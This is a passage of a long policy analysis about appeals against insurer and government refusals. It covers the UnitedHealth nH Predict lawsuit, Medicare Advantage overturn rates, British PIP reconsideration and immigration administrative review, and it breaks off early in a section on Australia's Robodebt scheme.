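This process starts with external review, unlike the prison systems described above. The plaintiffs stopped at various points, and none completed it. Many had paid for their own care, while others went without. UnitedHealth asked the court to dismiss the case because the plaintiffs had not finished the process.

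Patients whom the plan refuses to admit in the first place appeal by a different route. They ask the plan to reconsider, and if it upholds the refusal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. Most published statistics come from this route, so they are at best indirect evidence about the lawsuit.

### Why the judge waived the remaining appeals

Judge John Tunheim first had to decide whether the exhaustion rule applied. The plaintiffs argued that they were challenging how UnitedHealth made its decisions, not the decisions themselves. Tunheim decided that the rule did apply, because the claims were "inextricably intertwined" with the refused benefits.

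The rule has two parts. The first, **presentment**, requires the person to have submitted a claim for the benefit. All the plaintiffs had done this, and no judge can waive it. The second requires the person to finish the appeals, which none of the plaintiffs had done. Judges have been unable to waive this part in prisoners' suits since the 1996 law, but they can in Medicare cases. To decide whether to do so, they weigh three factors from the Supreme Court's decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976).

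**Is the claim collateral?** A collateral claim is separate from the request for benefits, as when somebody challenges an appeal procedure without asking for a payment. The plaintiffs failed on this factor because Tunheim found it hard to imagine a claim that arose under the Medicare Act and was also "wholly collateral" to a claim for benefits. His reasoning makes the factor nearly useless to Medicare patients, because the finding that their claims arise under the Act both requires them to exhaust administrative appeals and prevents the claims from being collateral. Judges in some similar benefit cases had found the claims collateral, but they had not first asked whether the claims arose under the statute.

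**Would waiting cause irreparable harm?** Harm is irreparable here if a later payment wouldn't undo it. In an earlier case, the court had found no such harm because the benefits continued during the appeal. These plaintiffs had to pay for care themselves or go without it, and they alleged that some patients who went without it got worse or died. Tunheim decided that this was enough to meet the irreparable harm requirement.

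The judge decided that finishing the appeals would be futile because of two practices the plaintiffs alleged. They said that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won, and that it ended the few appeals that neared the final stage by paying the claim. If so, almost nobody could get the final decision needed to go to court.

Tunheim waived exhaustion based on the second and third factors. It isn't settled whether a plaintiff needs all three. The federal appeals court for the region has joined them with "and" in one case and "or" in another, and another judge might have ruled for UnitedHealth. Tunheim relied on the Supreme Court's advice not to apply the factors mechanically. He also rejected UnitedHealth's argument that judges may waive exhaustion only for constitutional claims.

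The ruling doesn't establish that UnitedHealth did either of these things. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decides whether the case could go ahead on that basis. No court has yet tested the two allegations against evidence.

### How patients can win and still get nowhere

The two alleged practices have different effects. Issuing a new refusal after each successful appeal hurts the patient who won. In a hypothetical example, a patient needs 40 days in a facility, and the plan reviews coverage every 10 days and wrongly refuses it at each of the three reviews. The family has an 80% chance of appealing each refusal and a 90% chance of winning each appeal. The patient's chance of completing the 40 days is (0.8 × 0.9)³, or about 37%. The plan could truthfully report that 90% of appeals succeed even though most patients in this situation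 go home early.

Repeated refusals can also have an innocent explanation. Patients recover, and someone who needed daily therapy last week may not need it now, so a successful appeal against one refusal doesn't show that the next one is wrong. To judge whether recovery explains the repeated refusals, we would need to know how often a new refusal follows a successful appeal, and how soon. If it typically came two or three days later, recovery would be a poor explanation. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations asked UnitedHealthcare for both numbers.

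Patients have less reason to object when an insurer pays late-stage appeals, since they get the money. But each payment removes a case that might have led a judge to examine how the insurer makes its decisions, and it does nothing for the thousands of people who never appealed. Settling is usually sensible, but it becomes a problem when the law bars anyone from suing without a final decision, because the insurer then controls who gets one.

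Independent reviewers can't prevent either practice, because even when the first appeal is heard fairly, the insurer can still issue another refusal and choose when to pay. Both practices reduce the last factor in the formula for how many wrong decisions get put right, which is whether the reversal is carried out. An appeal system for automated decisions should therefore record what happens to people in the weeks after they win. It could also bar the operator from refusing the same thing again unless the operator can point to something that has changed.

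### What is left of the lawsuit

The waiver let the plaintiffs into court, but Tunheim still dismissed five of their seven claims, including those for insurance bad faith and for breach of state laws on unfair claims handling. The Medicare Act overrides state law on subjects that Medicare's own rules cover, and those rules govern how plans must make coverage decisions. To decide the five claims, he would have had to judge whether the refusals, or the use of nH Predict, were reasonable.

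The claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith survived. UnitedHealth's plan documents said that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make decisions about care. To decide whether the company kept that promise, a court only has to read the documents and find out who made the decisions. So the first big American lawsuit over AI and refused care now depends on that promise, and an insurer that had promised less might have faced no surviving claims.

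The remaining claims don't require the court to decide whether any patient needed more care. One measure of damages the plaintiffs propose is the extra premium members paid for a review by doctors that they allegedly did not get. Against this theory, UnitedHealth wanted to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops people from challenging in court a price that a regulator has approved. The plaintiffs replied in August 2026 that the company was more than a year late (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave*, 2026).

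The plaintiffs have done better at getting evidence. In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) required UnitedHealth to produce, among other things:

- documents about how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to supplant doctors' decisions
- any savings on post-acute care that it projected when it bought naviHealth
- pay, performance and disciplinary records for the coordinators and medical directors who work on these cases
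- the records of its internal AI Review Board on nH Predict, and the names of the board's members

Some of the documents go back to January 2017, before UnitedHealth used the tool, so the plaintiffs can compare its practices before and after. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* adds that the company must identify the staff who took part in refusing coverage to 300 members of the proposed class.

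The court did not order UnitedHealth to hand over the tool's source code, data, rules or medical guidelines. That is defensible in a contract case, where the question is who made the decisions, not how accurate the forecasts were. But the case may end without an outsider measuring the tool's accuracy.

The lawsuit is unlikely to be resolved quickly. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Magistrate Judge Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected members. Evidence gathering runs to March 2027, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, four years after it began. One plaintiff, William Hull, has died. In July, Asp (2026), a lawyer for the plaintiffs, filed *Plaintiffs’ Unopposed Motion for Substitution of Parties* to replace him with the executors of his estate.

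### How many refusals end in a reversal

In September 2026, posts spread online about a UnitedHealth AI with a 90% error rate. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, pointed out that the story was nearly three years old. The number seems to come from the complaint's allegation that patients win over 90% of their appeals against claim refusals, which would be an overturn rate rather than an error rate.

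The best overall figures are in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF. It uses data that all Medicare Advantage insurers must give to CMS. In 2024 insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests, or 7.7% of the total. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of these refusals, and insurers overturned 80.7% of the appealed refusals at least partly. Insurers therefore reversed about 9% of all refusals (roughly 380,000) at least partly, and about 3.6 million went unchallenged.

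High overturn rates predate UnitedHealth's use of nH Predict, which began in July 2019, so the tool did not create this pattern. In 2014–16, Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 75% of the refusals that people appealed, about 216,000 a year, according to *Medicare Advantage Appeal Outcomes and Audit Findings Raise Concerns* (2018), a report by HHS OIG, the internal watchdog of the Department of Health and Human Services.

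A newer KFF analysis gives a lower figure. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) uses numbers for 2025 that insurers had to post on their own websites. The average overturn rate was 67%, with Centene above 90% and Kaiser Permanente at 40%. It would be easy to conclude that insurers have become tougher on appeals since 2024, but the two figures measure different things:

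| | 2024 figure | 2025 figure |
|---|---|---|
| Overturn rate | 80.7% | 67% |
| Insurers | All | The six largest, with 69% of members |
| Requests | Standard and urgent | Standard only |
| Appeals | To the insurer | All levels, including external review, under CMS guidance |
| Averaging | Every appeal counts equally | Insurers' plans count in proportion to their membership |

The averaging alone could produce a large gap. Suppose two insurers have a million members each. One receives 1,000 appeals and overturns 40% of the refusals appealed, and the other receives 9,000 and overturns 90%. The overall overturn rate is 85% if every appeal counts equally, but 65% if insurers are weighted by membership. In 2024, Kaiser had few requests per member and patients appealed only 1.6% of its refusals, so weighting by membership gives its low overturn rate far more influence than weighting by appeals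 would.

### Skilled nursing refusals

The HHS inspector general's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities at 19 insurers in June 2024. The insurers refused 12% of requests. Patients and providers appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers overturned 95% of the refusals that were appealed. naviHealth handled half of the requests and refused 14% of them, compared with 11% of the requests that insurers handled themselves. Insurers overturned 97% of the naviHealth refusals that were appealed.

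MedPage Today took these counts from the full report in *Private Medicare Denies Long-Term and Rehab Care at Exceedingly High Rates* (2026): about 13,500 refusals, 2,445 appeals and 2,313 reversals. UnitedHealth received roughly 1,030 of the appeals (42%) and upheld only about three refusals. It had refused about 5,350 requests that month, so more than 4,000 of its refusals stood because nobody appealed.

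Assuming the insurers reversed only wrong refusals, between 17% and 99% of the 13,500 refusals were wrong. The low figure treats every refusal that nobody appealed as right, and the high figure treats them all as wrong. The appeal figures can't narrow that range, but the inspector general's planned review of a sample of post-acute care case files could.

These figures, including the 97%, are also weak evidence about the quality of nH Predict. They concern admissions in June 2024, and UnitedHealth says its coordinators had stopped using the tool for prior authorisation a year earlier. If that is true, ordinary human review produced refusals that were almost always overturned on appeal, which is hardly reassuring about the company.

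The inspector general also examined two kinds of facility that are more expensive. The table uses the rates and average costs in KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026). The costs are what traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, paid per stay in 2023. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Facility | Cost of a stay | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appealed refusals overturned | Share of all refusals reversed |
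|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | $16,000 | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | $24,000 | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term care hospital | $43,000 | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |

Between 13% and 17% of refusals end in a reversal for all three, although the overturn rates on appeal differ widely. When the insurer refuses costlier care, patients appeal more often, but the insurer reverses a smaller share of the refusals they appeal. Insurers may fight harder when more money is at stake, or more of these refusals may be right because a cheaper facility would be adequate.

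### Missing documents and other explanations

Insurers and researchers offer several reasons why a denial might be overturned even if the first decision wasn't bad. The most plausible is missing paperwork. A hospital sends an incomplete request, the plan refuses it, and the appeal includes the missing records. The refusal was reasonable given what the reviewer had seen. KFF accepts that this could account for some of the reversals.

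If 95% of appeals succeed because somebody finally sends the right records, the insurers' reviewers look better, but many of the people who didn't appeal probably also had good cases and incomplete files. The obvious remedy is for insurers to ask for the missing document before refusing. Missing paperwork also doesn't easily explain why overturn rates vary so much between insurers. Among appeals over inpatient rehabilitation, Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan overturned 86% of its refusals and Humana overturned 14%.

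A second explanation, which KFF attributes to the inspector general, is that Medicare Advantage plans may look more closely at appeals because any refusal they uphold goes automatically to an outside reviewer. The two other kinds of insurance in the 2025 data have no such automatic step. Insurers overturned 47% of appealed refusals in Medicaid managed care, which serves people on low incomes, and 43% in the marketplaces for individual insurance. The members and treatments also differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the mechanism makes sense because reviewers have a reason to be careful when they know someone will check their work.

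The industry's trade groups mostly defend prior authorisation itself. The Better Medicare Alliance replied to the inspector general that the data are from 2024 and that plans have since dropped more than 15% of prior authorisations in Medicare Advantage. America's Health Insurance Plans said the reports don't account for wide variation in the cost and quality of post-acute care. Their defence has some merit. Traditional Medicare, which has no shareholders, also requires prior authorisation for a short list of services it thinks people overuse, and it refused 22.9% of those requests in 2024.

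The inspector general found that for-profit plans denied skilled nursing care more often than nonprofit plans, and said financial incentives may partly explain the difference.

### When refusing too much pays

Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses 1,000 stays in skilled nursing facilities. A stay costs it $16,000. Assume that a refused patient goes home with care costing $4,000, so each refusal that stands saves $12,000, and that each appeal costs the insurer $500 to handle. (The $4,000 and $500 are invented.) If *a* is the appeal rate and *r* is the overturn rate, the insurer gains

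*1,000 × [(1 − a·r) × $12,000 − a × $500]*

At the inspector general's rates of 18% and 95%, the insurer reverses 171 of 1,000 refusals and saves about $9.9 million after paying for the appeals. The last column below shows the penalty per reversed refusal that would cancel this saving.

| Appeal rate | Overturn rate | Insurer's gain | Penalty that would cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 95% | $9.9 million | $57,600 |
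| 18% | 100% | $9.8 million | $54,200 |
| 50% | 95% | $6.1 million | $12,700 |
| 90% | 95% | $1.3 million | $1,500 |

Reversing every appealed refusal instead of 95% of them costs the insurer about $108,000, or roughly 1% of what it gains by refusing too much. So an insurer loses little by reversing nearly all appealed refusals, as long as few people appeal. A higher appeal rate would cost it far more, and AI tools that write appeals might raise the rate. But even if 90% of the patients appealed, the insurer would still gain a little by refusing too much.

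The sums leave out some costs. A patient who goes home too early may end up back in hospital at the plan's expense, and members may leave a plan that treats them badly. If those costs averaged more than about $9,900 per wrong refusal, the gain in the first row would disappear. The sums also don't show that anyone at UnitedHealth set out to refuse valid requests. An insurer could end up refusing them unintentionally, because it loses so little money from careless first reviews that nobody makes fixing them a priority.

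CMS already lowers a plan's star rating for quality when the independent reviewer disagrees with a refusal, but the plan can easily avoid this penalty by reversing itself first. KFF suggests that insurers who expect few appeals may therefore prefer to give in at once when someone does appeal. This would produce an overturn rate like UnitedHealth's 99.7% even if nobody there had reconsidered the medical question, but so would a careful second review of bad first decisions.

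Extending the penalty to reversals by the plan itself would make wrong refusals more expensive, but it would also give the plan a new reason to uphold refusals it ought to reverse, especially if it thought the patient would give up. It would be better to take a random sample of all refusals, like the one suggested for Ruth's insurer, and penalize the plan for each one that an independent doctor finds wrong. CMS doesn't yet routinely collect the data this would need. The inspector general recommended that it collect records of individual requests, including the type of service and the contractor involved. CMS has a voluntary pilot that collects more detail by service, and it expects to make that reporting compulsory in 2027.

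## British benefit and immigration decisions reviewed by the department that made them

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) changes about one in six of the first decisions on Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a disability benefit, that claimants ask it to reconsider, whereas Medicare insurers reverse about four in five of the refusals that patients appeal to them. Since October 2013, PIP claimants have had to ask the DWP for this "mandatory reconsideration" before an independent tribunal will hear them. The Immigration Act 2014 went further by replacing the right to appeal against many immigration decisions with an "administrative review" by the Home Office, the ministry that made those decisions.

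These reforms tested on a very large scale whether an organisation will correct its own mistakes when asked, though they did not involve AI. The DWP alone was receiving around 300,000 requests for reconsideration a year when Thomas and Tomlinson (2017) surveyed the field in *Mapping current issues in administrative justice*.

### What internal review promises

Mullen (2021), in *Internal Review Systems and Administrative Justice*, sets out the usual case for internal review. It should be quicker, cheaper and easier to use than a tribunal, because an official can look at the file again without a judge or a stressful hearing. It should also improve first decisions, both by making staff more careful and because a reviewer inside the organisation can often see why a decision went wrong and tell the person who made it.

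Critics feared that reviewers would miss most of the errors, and that the extra stage would delay the tribunal hearing or discourage people from seeking one. Losing twice may also feel worse than losing once. Sainsbury, writing about British benefits in 1994, added that claimants want to take part and to have officials treat them with respect, which a second look at the file doesn't offer.

Mullen describes internal reviews in Britain, Australia and Canada. In all three countries, people who disagree with a benefit decision must normally go through one before they reach an independent tribunal. The survey gives results only for the two British reforms. It found no convincing evidence for any of the main claims the DWP and the Home Office had made, which were that the reviews were reasonably accurate, saved money and improved first decisions.

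The verdict on money may be too harsh for benefits. The DWP estimated that reconsidering a new PIP claim cost £55, while an appeal cost it £211 and cost the courts about another £543. Mullen points out that a reconsideration saves money only if it prevents an appeal, and adds to the total cost if the case goes to the tribunal anyway. On these figures, the government as a whole breaks even if it prevents only about one appeal for every 14 reconsiderations. The DWP, which doesn't pay for the courts, needs to prevent about one for every four. But a prevented appeal saves the same amount whether the claimant got the benefit or gave up.

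In 2019 the typical reconsideration took six days for Employment and Support Allowance, a benefit for people too ill to work, but 69 days for PIP. By April 2026 the median for new PIP claims was 43 days. Mullen notes that the DWP has no time limit for finishing a reconsideration. In October 2026, 71,000 reconsiderations were outstanding for PIP and 88,500 for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, according to a minister's answer in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026).

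The government's Social Security Advisory Committee reported in 2016 that the officials who made the first decisions got little useful feedback from the colleagues who reconsidered those decisions.

### Where PIP claimants stop

The Department for Work and Pensions' *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) follows claimants in England and Wales from the first decision to the tribunal. Between January 2021 and December 2025, the DWP made 3.6 million first decisions after assessing the claimant, and claimants asked it to reconsider 710,000 of them. The table shows what had happened by March 2026. The third and fourth rows are estimates based on the published percentages.

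| Outcome | Per 100 completed reconsiderations |
|---|---|
| The DWP changed the award | 16 |
| The claimant lodged an appeal | 34 |
| The DWP gave way after the appeal, before a hearing | about 6 |
| The tribunal changed the decision | about 15 |
| The award stayed the same and the claimant did not appeal | at least 50 |

The DWP also publishes a higher success rate of 28% for reconsiderations over the five years to April 2026. That figure includes reviews of existing awards and refusals made before any assessment, such as refusals because a form was late.

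Tribunals found for the claimant in 65% of the cases they heard. For every 100 reconsiderations, the reconsideration stage corrected 16 decisions. The appeal stage corrected about 21, including cases the DWP conceded, even though only a third of claimants reached it.

The concessions are odd because the DWP had already looked at these cases twice. They are even more common when it has reviewed an existing award. In that group, the DWP changed 28% of awards at reconsideration and then conceded 45% of the resulting appeals before a judge heard them. Some claimants probably sent new evidence with their appeals. Officials may also read a file more carefully when they know they will have to defend it. KFF suggested the same explanation for the Medicare plans.

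The DWP says it loses so often at tribunals because judges see new evidence that its staff did not. Mullen reports that the department produced no statistics to support this, and that a parliamentary committee was not convinced. The explanation is still plausible. Thomas and Tomlinson point out that a tribunal can question the claimant in person, has more resources for each case and knows that a higher tribunal may check its reasoning. People who have an oral hearing also tend to do better than people whose appeals a judge decides on paper.

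In 2019 the DWP started contacting claimants during reconsideration to ask for more evidence, and the share of awards it changed rose from 23% in January to 39% in December. This is only a before-and-after comparison, and the share has since fallen to about 26%. Still, such a large rise within a year suggests that the low success rate was due in good part to reviewers rereading the same papers.

PIP may soon change. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Timms Review recommends overhaul of disability benefits system* (2026) announced the final report of a government review on 24 November.

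### What the people who stop can tell us

At least half of the claimants in the table lost at reconsideration and went no further. The figures don't show that all of them were victims of the process, or that they were satisfied, as the American states assumed their prisoners were.

If the people who stopped had cases as good as those of the people who appealed, about 31 of the 50 would have won. If they stopped because the DWP's letter convinced them the decision was right, perhaps none would have. Over the five years, the two estimates differ by roughly 200,000 people.

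The tribunal's success rate doesn't show whether reconsideration works either. Mullen argues that if reconsideration were catching bad decisions, then, other things being equal, there would be fewer appeals and claimants would win a smaller share of them. The share they won instead rose from about 40% to about 65% in the years after the reform. This could mean that reconsideration misses errors, but it could also mean that it mainly discourages people with weak cases from appealing. Suppose 100 people used to appeal, and 40 of them had good cases and won. The new stage corrects no decisions, but it discourages 41 of the 60 with weak cases from appealing, along with 5 of the 40 who would have won. The tribunal now hears 54 appeals and allows 35, which is 65%.

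The available evidence suggests that discouragement leads some people to stop after reconsideration. Organisations that help claimants told the parliamentary committee that they often regarded reconsideration as merely a step to get through before an appeal, and that some claimants gave up after it without necessarily agreeing with the decision. The DWP's own survey for 2014–15 found that claimants thought the process long, complicated and prone to error. This evidence does not show how many of those who gave up would have won an appeal.

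An experiment could show whether claimants who don't appeal have good cases. The DWP could pick half of the unsuccessful claimants at random, offer to lodge their appeals for them, and compare the results with those of the other half. If the extra appellants won about as often as people who appeal without the offer, many good cases would be dropping out of the current process. If they hardly ever won, the DWP could fairly say that most people stop for good reasons.

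### Tired applicants and councils that learn

The best research on why people don't pursue a review is about homelessness. Since 1997, people who disagree with an English council's decision on their application for housing have had to ask the council to review it before they can go to court. In *Reconsidering Mandatory Reconsideration*, Cowan, Dymond and colleagues surveyed councils five times between 1998 and 2014 and spent about a year in each of two areas, watching officials at work and interviewing applicants.

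On paper the procedure is easy. The applicant has 21 days to ask, needs no knowledge of the law, and can then sit back while a more senior official decides the case afresh. Yet hardly anyone asks. In the first half of 2014, 61% of the councils that answered had five or fewer requests, and 77% had no court appeals at all. (Few court appeals would be likely anyway, since the court considers only points of law.)

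Cowan and colleagues concluded from the fieldwork that "applicant fatigue" was one of several reasons for the low number of requests. By the time applicants can ask for a review, they have already faced questions about their immigration status, whether they are homeless, whether they count as a priority and whether they caused their own homelessness. Fatigue can reduce the number of appeals before the first review begins, and a simpler form won't relieve it.

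Applicants also use more help than the process was designed for. In 1998, 10% of councils said that lawyers represented at least half of the people asking for reviews. By 2014, 37% said so, and some housing managers were advising applicants to get help. It isn't clear that lawyers improve the result. The 2010 survey found a link between having a lawyer and succeeding at review, but the 2014 survey didn't.

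Cowan and colleagues nevertheless make the best argument for internal review. Most people with a wrong decision never complain, so the quality of first decisions matters more to them than any appeal. A reviewer who works close to the front-line staff is better placed to teach them than a distant judge. In 2014, 82% of the councils said reviews had improved their first decisions, up from 71% in 2003. If that is right, sending complaints straight to an independent body could help the few people who complain but harm the many who don't.

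This second promise of internal review has some support, but the evidence is weak, as Cowan and colleagues admit. It consists mainly of senior officers' opinions of their own service, and they may not all have meant the same thing by quality. Homelessness teams are also small, whereas the DWP makes millions of decisions a year, so a reviewer's comments there must pass through a much larger organisation to reach the original decision-makers. At an insurer that uses an AI agent, reviewers could sit next to the claims staff and still never meet the engineer who can fix the date-matching.

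### Administrative review instead of an appeal

The immigration reform is a harder test of internal review because most people cannot go to a tribunal afterwards. Before 2014, people could appeal against 17 types of immigration decision. The Act cut these to four, mainly concerning asylum, human rights and rights under European law. The government mainly argued that people with no case were using appeals to delay their removal. Mullen says the government has never substantiated this.

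When the Home Office refuses a work or student visa, the applicant can now ask it for an administrative review. The applicant has 14 days to apply from within Britain or 28 from abroad, and usually pays £80, which the Home Office refunds if it withdraws the decision. The applicant must say what mistake the caseworker made, and the reviewer considers new evidence only in narrow circumstances. If the caseworker didn't believe the applicant, the reviewer decides only whether that view was unreasonable, not who was right. If the review fails, the applicant can only seek judicial review.

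In the early years the reviews found few mistakes. In 2015–16 only 8% of reviews for people already in Britain succeeded, and a year later only 3.4% did. Around the time of the reform, tribunals allowed about 49% of immigration appeals, and the Home Office had estimated that about 60% of those successes were due to its caseworkers' mistakes. Together, these figures imply that roughly 29% of appeals involved a mistake that a review is supposed to catch. The two routes deal with different cases, so the gap between 29% and 8% doesn't show how many mistakes the reviews missed.

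Inspectors reread files to look for errors that reviewers had missed. In one sample from their first inspection, they found 20 wrong refusals, of which the reviewers had spotted 10. Among refusals of people applying from abroad, the reviewers had spotted 20 of the 26 wrong ones. These samples are small, but they give a direct estimate of how often reviewers change the wrong decisions they see, which can't be worked out from the overturn rate.

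By 2025 the reviewers seemed to be more accurate, but the main review unit had become extremely slow. *An inspection of Administrative Reviews* (Tuckett, 2026), the latest report on these reviews from the borders and immigration inspectorate, found that the unit had done a good job of identifying and correcting mistakes in most of the 121 cases inspectors examined.

In 2014 the government promised to finish reviews within 28 days. The Home Office dropped that standard in 2021, and since then about 90% of the unit's decisions have taken longer than 28 days. In June 2025 reviews took an average of 185 days for applicants in Britain and 207 for those abroad. Students missed the start of their courses and workers lost job offers. Winning a review after the course has begun does not give the student a remedy.

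Some of the delay comes after the reviewer has agreed with the applicant, because the unit can't issue visas to people abroad. It sends the case back to the office that refused it, sometimes to the same official. The unit also tracks its work on spreadsheets, and a wrongly logged case may stay lost until the applicant writes to ask about it.

The delay can help applicants who are in Britain, because they can usually stay while they wait, however weak their case is. A reform meant to stop people from prolonging their stay with hopeless appeals now lets them stay a good deal longer for an £80 fee.

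A separate team reviews decisions made at the border. It is the faster of the two teams, answering about 96% of requests within 28 days, but inspectors were unhappy with the reasoning in seven of the 11 cases they looked at.

### Did the reviews save £182 million?

The inspectorate asked in 2020 for a full evaluation of the new system, and the Home Office published one on 31 July 2026. *Review of appeals process changes in the Immigration Act 2014* (2026) reports that the average review took 362 days in 2024. An ordinary immigration appeal took about 16 weeks in the spring of 2013, so reviews, which were meant to be quicker, were taking about three times as long as the appeals they had replaced.

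The evaluation attributes the delays to rising numbers and to the scheme for EU citizens who wanted to stay after Brexit. Reviewers in that scheme accepted new evidence, and reviews took an average of 523 days in 2024. But the scheme isn't the whole explanation, because the inspectors' averages of 185 and 207 days are for other applicants. The Home Office concludes that it should keep excluding new evidence from reviews outside the scheme. That would keep them quick, but the PIP figures suggest they would also correct few mistakes.

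According to the evaluation, each review cost the Home Office £246 by 2024–25, but the department collected an average fee of only £20.10 after refunds and waivers. This left it about £35 million short over ten years. An appeal would have cost the courts and the Ministry of Justice about £1,396 after the fee, so they saved an estimated £217 million, leaving a net saving of £182 million.

These totals imply about 155,500 reviews. (The published cost of a tribunal's day, £4,249, doesn't quite produce the published cost of an appeal. One of them may be a misprint, and it makes a difference of about £9 million.)

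The whole estimate assumes that every person who asked for a review would otherwise have appealed. If instead there would have been *s* appeals for each review, then

*net saving = 155,500 × (s × £1,396 − £226)*

| Appeals avoided per review (*s*) | Net saving over ten years |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | none |
| 0.5 | £73 million |
| 1 (the Home Office's assumption) | £182 million |
| 2 | £399 million |

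Many reviews probably did not replace an appeal. Tuckett notes that people refused abroad under the points-based system, which covered work and study, could already get an administrative review before the 2014 Act, so those reviews would have happened without it. Applicants to the EU scheme also had a right of appeal, so a failed review may have come before an appeal. Reviews in that scheme did prevent some appeals, since the Home Office believes that appeals rose after it stopped offering reviews.

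Other evidence suggests that *s* could be above one. In 2013 the government forecast that the reform would prevent about 39,500 appeals a year. Reviews averaged under 16,000 a year, and in 2019 the rate was about 9,000. If the forecast was roughly right, most of the people who would once have appealed didn't ask for a review. Some will have made a fresh application or brought a human rights claim, which still carries a right of appeal. The rest presumably accepted the refusal.

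The saving is therefore fairly robust, since it disappears only if fewer than about one review in six replaced an appeal, although the calculation leaves out judicial reviews, which the Home Office had expected to increase. But the saving doesn't show that the remedy works, because the estimate rises whenever someone gives up challenging a decision. The evaluation has no evidence from applicants about whether the process was fair or usable, and it leaves out their costs from waiting. Its conclusion that administrative review is an "adequate remedy" compared with the old appeals rests mainly on the savings and on results from before 2019. The inspectors read the files and heard from applicants, so their conclusion that administrative review is no longer an effective way to correct mistakes is better supported.

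### Three ways to combine review and appeal

An internal review can come before an appeal, replace it, or start automatically when somebody appeals.

| Design | British example | After a failed review | If the reviewer is slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before appeal | PIP since 2013 | The claimant has to start an appeal | The appeal waits |
| Review instead of appeal | Work and student visas since 2014 | Only judicial review is left | The applicant waits |
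| Appeal that triggers a review | Supplementary Benefit in the 1960s | The hearing goes ahead | The hearing goes ahead |

Replacing the appeal is the worst of these for anyone with a good case, because no outsider checks the facts and the reviewer faces few consequences for being late or wrong. It could be tolerable where the stakes are low. Cowan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to efficiency in such cases, and more to independent review where a decision matters greatly to the person. By that test, it was odd to remove the appeal against visa refusals. The government is now considering something similar for certain asylum cases, although Tuckett says the new reviewers would be independent of the Home Office.

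When a review comes first, people can still go to a tribunal, but they have to object twice. At least half of the PIP claimants drop out at the second objection. A deadline for the reviewer would help, especially if claimants could treat a missed deadline as a refusal and go to the next stage, as prisoners in West Virginia can, though they would still need the energy to object again.

The third design avoids this. Somebody who disagrees with a decision lodges an appeal, and the department must then review the decision before the hearing. Ison, a critic of internal review whose 1999 work Mullen discusses, was willing to accept internal review if it didn't delay the appeal. Britain used this design in the late 1960s, when an appeal about Supplementary Benefit, which went to people on low incomes, automatically triggered a review. In one sample, officials settled 23% of the appeals without a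 hearing, and the other claimants kept their place without having to do anything further. Mullen recommends returning to this arrangement. Medicare Advantage has a similar one, in which upheld admission refusals go automatically to an outside reviewer.

Tribunals would get many more cases, some of them hopeless. Suppose that, for every 100 PIP reconsiderations, half of the 50 claimants who now stop went on to a hearing, and only a fifth of those won. Tribunals would hear 25 more appeals at about £754 each, and five more people would get the right award, at a cost of nearly £3,800 per correction. Whether that is worth paying depends on the size of the award and how long it lasts. The department that made the mistakes would bear at least part of the cost, and could reduce it by making fewer mistakes or settling good cases early.

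The concessions in PIP appeals and the Home Office's interest in catching weak refusals before a hearing both suggest that officials would still take the review seriously even if a judge was going to decide anyway. The Home Office has a pre-appeal review process, which the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration's *Current inspections* lists as the subject of a new inspection.

People should be able to drop their appeal if the review gives them what they wanted or persuades them that the decision was right. But a department could offer half the money and ask the claimant to close the case. It would be safer for the appeal to continue unless the claimant has seen what she would be giving up and then says in writing that she is satisfied. Silence should count as a wish to continue, because a tired or ill person is likely not to reply.

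The design should suit automated decisions particularly well. One argument for a separate first stage is that it avoids expensive tribunal hearings, but an AI agent could recheck a claim in seconds, for almost nothing, while the claimant waits for a hearing. If Ruth's insurer used this design, her first email would start the recheck and reserve her place with an outside reviewer. The insurer would then have until the hearing to find the right flight.

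## Robodebt, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and the limits of ombudsmen

When a British tribunal finds for a claimant, it corrects only that claimant's award. That may be enough if an official misread a file. But an automated system applies the same rule to everybody, so a bad rule produces the same wrong decision thousands of times, and most of the people affected never appeal. Australia and the Netherlands both learned this through benefit scandals in the 2010s. Ombudsmen in both countries investigated in 2017, but each government took more than two further years to change course.

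Robodebt did simple division, and the Dutch system scored applications for risk. Neither was an AI agent, but their simplicity makes the failures easy to follow.

### How Robodebt turned a yearly income into a debt

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS) ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. DHS ran Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits. The scheme compared the earnings people had reported to Centrelink with those their employers had reported to the tax office. For the three financial years from 2010–11, this comparison produced 866,857 possible overpayments, according to the public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023). Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduces the inquiry's findings at length.

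A mismatch didn't prove that anyone had been overpaid. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, while the employer's figure was often a single total for a whole year or job. If the person did not explain the mismatch online, the system divided the total evenly between the fortnights, a method called income averaging, and recalculated the benefit.

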